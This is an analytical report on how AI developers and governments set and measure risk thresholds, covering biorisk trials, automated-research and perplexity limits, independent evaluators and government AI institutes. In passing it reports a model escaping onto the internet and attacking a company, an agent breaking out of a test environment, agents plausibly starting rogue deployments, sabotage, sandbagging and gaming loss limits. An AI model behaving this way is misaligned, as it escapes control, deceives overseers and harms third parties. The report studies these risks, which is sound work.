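Peppin and colleagues, who included staff of the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Studies were small and often left out important details, and those that compared AI with the internet found no significant increase in risk. Information is also only an early part of what an attacker needs. They called for research on the whole chain of steps, including access to materials, equipment and specialised skills.

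Three of the four studies it tabulated involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Deloitte bought that company in April 2024, and Deloitte staff later carried out the red-teaming and graded the uplift trial for Opus 4. If their methods have a weakness, it may affect several results that look independent.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) replies that the models have changed. In written trials, AI made little difference in 2023 but a large one by mid-2025. Anthropic admits that such trials are imperfect proxies, and says the risk is of an unlikely event with very severe consequences. That is a reasonable basis for precautions, but it does not answer the complaint about the other steps in making a weapon.

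*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory techniques, so inexperience is a poor defence. The Active Site trial gives some support both to this argument and to the view that inexperience is a barrier. Over half the people without AI succeeded at a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on hands-on experience, but fewer than one in 14 completed all three core tasks.

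The trial also did not test every step, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to suitable facilities. The omitted obstacles may matter less for these people, but they are not the novices whom most of the tests are about.

### How system cards settled the question in 2026

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. It judges that Opus 5 poses no more of this risk than Claude Mythos 5, and gives it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

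This makes tests of help for novices less relevant to whether a new Claude model gets ASL-3. Another high score on the VCT would not change that decision. A convincing finding that the model gave no help could in principle justify removing the safeguards, but showing that would take a much larger trial than Active Site's. Tests of help for experts trying to make new weapons are now more likely to change Anthropic's decision, but METR expects such help to be much harder to study. Researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before.

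Other developers are still testing novices. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small paper-based trial of whether Beam gave a novice more help with planning than Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. Graders looked for 14 features that a workable plan should have. The trial covered only one hazard and no laboratory work, and Reflection says the result is not statistically significant.

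Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense if attackers could use the existing one anyway. But this method can miss a gradual increase in danger. If each of five successive models gives 1.2 times as much help as the one before, every comparison looks harmless, even though the fifth model gives about 2.5 times as much help as the model before the first. Comparing each model with internet access alone would reveal the total increase. Reflection has begun laboratory trials, which it intends for models more capable than Beam.

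## Deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards

Developers' safety frameworks also cover the danger that AI models will greatly speed up AI research. New abilities, including ones that would help people build weapons, could then appear faster than anyone could test them or prepare safeguards. But the pace of research depends on a company's staff, computers and choice of projects as well as its models, so nobody can measure the effect by testing a model on a set of questions.

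### Thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. Anthropic (2023) introduced an equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and rewrote it in February 2026 with a threshold for automating research and development.

| Threshold | Wording | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet its High standard |
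| OpenAI, Critical | Either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | Halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | The ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" | Pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap |

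In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve, which is harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity. For example, if half of all progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from extra computing power, doubling researchers' output makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold for automated research has fairly mild consequences. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. For automated research, it promises only to pursue goals it calls "ambitious but achievable". It may pause development, but the policy does not require it to.

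Reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold has a much more drastic consequence, yet the company is deliberately heading towards it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI therefore has to work out whether its safeguards will be ready in time.

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. When safeguards require this much extra computing power, a company has a reason to hope its model falls below the threshold.

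The 2025 framework also favours risks that OpenAI can score. A risk gets formal thresholds only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that tests can closely track the potential for harm. If an ability does not meet all five, OpenAI puts it on a list for further research. That list includes undermining safeguards and carrying out long series of harmful actions without human direction. The rule is defensible because a threshold that nobody can measure may give false comfort. But it leaves some of the abilities most relevant to losing control of a model without a threshold at which OpenAI must stop.

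*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 essay, argues that nobody can measure the self-improvement threshold either. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one with another, or say how many months "several" means. Even Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms improve, which the essay calls the field's best-measured trend, has a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is also a problem for Anthropic's threshold, because a developer that knows the normal pace only to within a factor of three may struggle to tell when it has doubled.

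The essay also argues that OpenAI's threshold would trigger too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. The essay instead proposes requiring a halt once an independent body judges that METR's estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time has reached two months. This rule is much clearer, but applying it would require measuring how long people take on such tasks. Timing one expert on each of 50 two-month tasks would take more than eight years of work.

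Vaguely worded thresholds can cause disputes even after a serious incident. In July 2026, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) disagreed over whether this met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and one called on the company to explain how the threshold worked.

### What settled the question in 2026

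Anthropic used three main kinds of evidence about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists them as sets of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of staff who used the model.

The task sets were the easiest to score and the first to stop being useful. Anthropic reported in a system card that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The high scores could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, but they did not show that it had, because a short task with a clear answer is easier to automate than deciding what to study.

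Anthropic then had to rely more on judgement. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold it used at the time, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, similar to what its policy would have required above the threshold. As with the ASL-3 decision on biological weapons, Anthropic took some of the precautions while the question was still unanswered.

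The staff survey was also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, and found that the evidence did not establish this. The survey had too few respondents and answer options, its framing could have affected the results, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

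METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and there were no public reports that it had done so. The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In one Anthropic survey, heavy users' median estimate was that AI had doubled their productivity, and their average estimate was that it had more than tripled it. Yet in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, so they probably do save time, but the trial is a good reason not to treat people's estimates as measurements.

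Measuring output has its own problems. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large increase in the amount of code a company writes can go with a much smaller increase in research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that half eight times as fast. They will finish a project in 56% of the time, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double their speed. (Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.)

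Evaluators can set more realistic tasks, but the results are harder to interpret. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview tried to solve an unpublished machine-learning research problem. It tested hypotheses and fixed its own mistakes but missed the final insight. The model had very little time, so the test probably understated its ability. But the problem had a clear measure of success, which may have made it unusually suitable for AI. Someone still had to judge what the result implied about research in general.

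Anthropic also tracks progress with a version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so models don't all have to take every test. By this measure, Anthropic seems to have made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. If that pace continued, it would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but the index cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration, because extra computing power or a good human idea could have the same effect.

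The best evidence may be too commercially sensitive to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

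In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed regularly publishing figures on the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first figure would help outsiders notice a change, but it would not measure how fast the research moves. If AI did 90% of the work, the 10% left to people could still determine how quickly a project finished.

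### Richard Ngo's four criteria

Many of these difficulties fit a list that Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, drew up while working at OpenAI. Ngo worried that people were designing safety evaluations because something had to be done and evaluations were something they could do. Many proposals failed all four of Ngo's criteria:

- **Scientific rigour.** An evaluation should be simple enough for onlookers to see that its designers couldn't have rigged it to get the result they wanted.
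- **Signal across scales.** It should show improvement over a wide range of ability, because a pass-or-fail test is informative only when models are close to passing.
- **A clearly worrying ability.** People outside AI safety should also find the ability alarming, as they do with hacking or deception.
- **A useful response.** The designers should know what action a result would lead to.

Tests of research automation do badly on the first criterion. Ngo doubts that anyone can reliably predict a model's scientific impact by testing the model alone, since that impact depends on the world around it. The tests can do better on the second criterion if they measure a rate of progress instead of looking for a fully automated researcher. On the fourth, OpenAI's Critical threshold is much stronger than Anthropic's because it requires a halt.

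Ngo thinks these tests also fail the third criterion because they worry only people who already believe AI could cause a catastrophe. A policymaker may hear that AI is doing AI research and think mainly of cheaper software. But many people dismiss the danger because it sounds like science fiction, and seeing AI improve itself could make it seem more real. There is little evidence either way. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. But Anthropic's leaders were already worried, so the delay does not show that such evidence would persuade a sceptic.

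Ngo also expected demonstrations and alarming incidents to prompt more action than evaluations would. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 partly supports this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that when one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. However, OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra followed an assessment based largely on tests, so evaluations can also prompt action if a company has decided in advance what it will do.

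### Computing power as a legal limit

Lawmakers have relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is much easier to calculate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

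Developers can estimate this figure before training starts. As a rule of thumb, it is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model reads. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European limit but below the Californian one.

Better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computation, which weakens these limits. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The amount of computation is still an easy way to decide which developers deserve attention, but it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

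### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. They present this as a way to keep building smarter AI without losing human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

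Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of $N$ tokens, it is:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, based on the tokens before it. Suppose the model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. If the model had given every token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

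Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. A lower loss means better predictions. Pretraining loss is the loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure eight days earlier and published the company's own figures. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The figures must be logarithms of perplexity, because perplexity itself cannot be lower than 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

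In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A further fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one.

The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which its models had not seen in training. There was little of it, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sudden change might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts it is possible.

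Pachocki wants companies to stay within common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they do not specify the level of that limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if a company did not. Until someone settles these points, companies would not have to act on any perplexity score.

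### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

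| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Anthropic would have to obey any industry-wide limit, so it has an interest in what the limit measures. But OpenAI's figures support Kaplan's point. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stay close to GPT-4's loss, they could still have made most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025.

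Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could easily game the measure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a company could change its training so that its loss looks worse without making the model any weaker. A simpler problem arises if companies report loss per token. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 40. The average is 1.6 if the developer divides the passage into 25 tokens and 2.0 if it uses 20 longer ones, although the model predicts the passage equally well.

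A limit on loss would reverse the usual incentive in benchmarking, because developers would want their models to look worse at predicting text than they are. Deliberate underperformance would be a bigger concern than contamination.

The third drawback of limiting pretraining to allow more time for safety research is that it would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against people's intentions, because a model can learn bad habits from a badly designed task. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

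Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The second is closely related to the decision, since Altman and Brockman want to know whether people can still monitor the models. The third raises again the question that Anthropic found hard to answer earlier in the year.

### The case for a simple number

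Loss still has advantages as a limit. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping is cheaper and the model has had less chance to do harm. Kaplan agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a limit on computing power, loss reflects better algorithms, which seem to be an important cause of recent progress.

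The errors from a limit on loss are also fairly predictable. According to Kaplan, a model's loss tends to indicate the least it can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore a good sign that a model is strong, so the limit would rarely stop a weak one. The main danger is that it would let strong models through, and a second limit could help prevent this. For example, a rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3.

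A numerical threshold also leaves less room for interpretation than a verbal one. It is easier to agree on whether 0.79 is below 0.80 than on what counts as a superhuman researcher. Altman and Brockman add that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. Rivals can agree to a rule more easily if they can check whether the others are following it.

Companies' own figures would not be enough for checking, because companies measure loss on different texts and in different units. Only the shapes of their curves are comparable. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text, run every company's model on it and report loss per character. Companies would then gain no advantage from changing how they split text into tokens. But a company could still leave code out of pretraining, so that its model scores poorly on code, and teach the model to program later.

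The hardest part is deciding where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Perplexity meets Ngo's first two criteria much better than tests of research automation do, because it is fairly objective and registers small improvements. But most people can't interpret a fall from 0.80 to 0.75, and no expert can reliably say what a model could do at the lower figure. A perplexity limit would probably work best as a trigger for slower and more relevant tests, with training paused until they were complete.

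### Evaluators inside the companies

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). It named none for self-improvement, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. OpenAI therefore had the final say on a threshold that could have required it to stop development.

Both companies have since given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce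 and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Critics argue that evaluators who depend on a company for access will avoid questions that might lose them that access. Even without explicit pressure, evaluators may hold back because they know the company's staff, hope to work there or want to be invited back. They may also adopt the company's assumption that it can continue unless someone finds a danger. They would then ask whether a model has crossed a threshold, rather than the more demanding question of whether the company has shown that it is safe to continue.

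Defenders reply that few people have the necessary skills and that many of those who do will inevitably have ties to the industry. Legislators would also find it easier to require independent testing if organisations already knew how to do it. Without access, evaluators could test only public models, and the most dangerous models may be ones that companies use internally.

METR has published findings that AI companies would not welcome, which is some evidence against the critics. It publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from its later assessment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without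 people's knowledge.

These examples show that an evaluator with access can publish unwelcome answers, but not which questions it decided not to ask. Evaluators could help readers judge this by publishing the questions they proposed and the ones the company refused. METR's list of the evidence it could not discuss is a partial step toward this. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because examiners have a legal right to inspect banks, while AI companies give evaluators access voluntarily. An evaluator planning an awkward question therefore still has to consider whether the company will renew its access.

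## Questions avoided because they are controversial

Embedded assessors depend on a company's goodwill, while people who ask questions for a government have to consider what politicians will tolerate. Officials may abandon a question because asking it causes an outcry, even if it has a clear answer that would help someone make a decision.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, started paying for work on prediction markets in 2001. One project was the Policy Analysis Market, where members of the public would have traded contracts on events in the Middle East. The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design it, describes the plans in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

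The market would have covered eight countries. Every quarter, traders would have forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, along with American military activity and financial involvement there. Other contracts would have covered world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, would have judged how much instability each country had seen. It charged so much that the team dropped its original plan to cover the whole world.

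Traders could also have bet on combinations of events. Suppose the prices implied a 20% chance that American troops would leave Saudi Arabia, a 6% chance that they would leave and serious unrest would follow, and a 12% chance that they would stay and there would be serious unrest anyway. The chance of unrest would then be 6/20, or 30%, if the troops left, and 12/80, or 15%, if they stayed. An official could not conclude from these prices alone that leaving would double the risk, because the Pentagon might withdraw the troops only if it saw trouble coming. But the comparison is much more relevant to deciding whether to withdraw them than a forecast of unrest alone.

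In *Policy Markets*, Hanson calls this a policy market, one whose main purpose is to inform a choice between policies through its prices. The question about Saudi Arabia had an obvious decision-maker, because the Pentagon decides where to station American troops. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would have taken the prices into account. The team chose a public market partly because no single agency was very interested in working with them, and analysts later made little use of the classified prediction market that opened in 2010.

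The market might also have failed for practical reasons. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. Later laboratory experiments were more encouraging. Six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, enough to give a probability to every combination of eight yes-or-no events, and a new trading system was the most accurate of those the team compared.

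### How two examples ended the project

The project's website included a faint picture of a sample trading screen. To make it more colourful, the president of the company building the market had added two examples of miscellaneous contracts, one on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and one on a missile attack by North Korea.

On July 28, 2003, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan showed the website to reporters at a press conference, where Dorgan called the project offensive and "nearly useless" (Wyden and Dorgan, 2003). The next morning, newspapers called it "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque" (quoted in Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*). The Pentagon cancelled it later that day, three days before the first 100 testers could register.

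According to Hanson, nobody in Congress asked the team during the intervening day whether the accusations were correct or whether it could remove the most offensive parts. The team could have deleted both examples without affecting the question about Saudi Arabia. RCR Wireless reports that Senator Barbara Boxer wanted to "end the careers" of whoever thought of the project. An official who heard that would have had good reason to avoid anything similar, however useful.

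The project had some defenders. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), the press release announcing the cancellation, still argued that futures markets had proved good at predicting things like election results. Senator John Warner told a hearing that nobody had tried to keep the plan secret, according to CNN Money's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003). Econlib (2005) describes a later working paper in which Hanson found that better-informed press coverage had been more favourable. Hanson was not a neutral judge, but the post's author had also noticed that daily news reports were more scornful than slower publications.

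Hanson also says the senators were wrong to claim that people could bet on individual terrorist attacks. This only partly answers their objection, because the website advertised a contract on an assassination, and traders could have profited from a general rise in terrorist killings. The team had limited bets to a few tens of dollars, so nobody could have made much money by planning an attack. But some people would object to any profit from murder, and more accurate forecasts would not change their minds.

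Controversy over the questions may not have been the only cause. The Senate had already voted to stop funding the DARPA office in charge of the market, because of privacy concerns about a different project, Total Information Awareness. The House had kept the money in its version of the budget, so the market could still have gone ahead. The office was also easy to attack because its head, John Poindexter, was known for his part in the Iran–Contra arms scandal of the 1980s.

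### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. The government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under societal impacts, one of four areas for early tests.

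The institute soon showed that it could score such questions. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described a test in which a model gave career advice to imaginary teenagers. For one interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told that the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time when told that they were less affluent. In the second case, it usually suggested becoming a historian. The researchers chose careers because biased advice could affect how much someone earns. A school looking for a careers chatbot would have had good reason to reject this model.

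On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, with a new team to study criminal misuse. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

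Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" when a government agency dropped its focus on bias in AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" (UKTN, 2025).

In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) replied that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, and that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. A ministerial statement the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), added that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

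That is hard to reconcile with the plans from 2023, but it fits what the institute had been publishing. The AI Security Institute's list of its blog posts shows that by May 2024 it was reporting tests of cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities and of safeguards. No title or summary dated after February 2024 mentions bias. The list may leave out some research, but it suggests that the institute had largely stopped publishing bias tests about a year before Kyle's announcement, while the government that had promised them was still in power.

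Since the change, the institute has still published studies on some sensitive subjects, including whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and why models flatter their users. Some of these studies could easily embarrass a politician or an AI company.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government made a similar change on June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre would test for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also check foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and represent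 American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

The word "demonstrable" could favour scorable questions. Testers can show that a model finds software flaws, but showing in advance that people would lose control of a future model is much harder. Lutnick gave only examples, so the centre could still study loss of control. But Kyle was more explicit, writing that Britain must not ignore risks from the models themselves.

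Much of the American work continued. The two countries' institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they worked together again to assess the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to MacKenzie, who works for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, had described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

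The centre's work also continued to include questions about speech. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told it to research whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. By August 2026 it had reportedly stopped publishing them. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked whether these tests would continue and about reports that officials had blocked the centre from publishing assessments of models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and was relying on press reports, and the letter does not establish why publication stopped.

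| | Published before the change | Published after the change |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Tests of biased career advice, cyber, chemical and biological abilities, AI agents and safeguards | Tests of cyber and biological abilities, sabotage, fraud, persuasion and advice to voters |
| US institute | Joint tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Joint cyber test of Kimi K3; tests of Chinese models for propaganda, until it reportedly stopped publishing them |

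### Political avoidance or sensible specialisation

The institute has a good case for specialising. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. With only about two dozen researchers in early 2024, the institute could not study everything. Outsiders can repeat the career-advice test if they have access to a chatbot, but few know enough about weapons or state hackers to design a realistic test of either.

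But neither government said that bias was too hard to measure, and the British institute had already measured it. Kyle's reason, public expectations, was political rather than scientific. An institute can also specialise without its minister announcing which subjects it will avoid. Such an announcement may discourage staff from proposing questions that nobody has formally banned.

Specialisation also works only if someone else takes over the abandoned questions. One of Kyle's examples was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop ways of reducing bias. That is useful, but it doesn't test the leading models before release. The institute had early access to some of those models. Academics without that access can test a model for bias only after release, when a school may already have bought it.

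In Britain, specialisation probably explains most of the change in the tests, since the institute had moved away from bias before Kyle's announcement. Politics seems a better explanation for the announcement's wording. The American evidence of avoidance is somewhat stronger, because the centre had clear instructions to study propaganda and then reportedly stopped publishing the results. However, it might have stopped for another reason, such as a staff shortage or a decision to keep the findings secret. Changes of leadership may also have contributed, as the centre had three leaders between April and August 2026.

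### The Zero Energy cyber test

A narrow remit can still produce very useful tests. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

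The institute tested three OpenAI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra had only 11 completed runs because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | Critical |
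| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | Critical |

The results match OpenAI's ratings exactly. They are better evidence than a perfect score on ExploitBench, because the Critical threshold covers new attacks on well-protected systems by a model given only a general goal. Zero Energy required the models to find a way into such a system without human help. The institute concluded from the results that AI's cyber abilities had advanced rapidly since April.

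Twelve successes in a row are also unlikely to be a lucky streak. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of achieving them. But this applies only to one network, and another company's defences might be much harder to beat.

The test conditions were easier than those of a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up mistake gave the model extra access. This access weakens the comparison with OpenAI's threshold, since the models had more than a general goal to work from. It was probably not decisive if GPT-5.6 Sol had it too, because that model still failed.

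The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That was appropriate for a test of ability, since OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, but the results do not show what an ordinary user could achieve. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

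OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before the institute published the results, so the test could not have influenced that decision. The results could still have given the company a reason to reconsider if Astra had failed every run. The test was also useful to other decision-makers. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it advised IT teams to expose less of their networks to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

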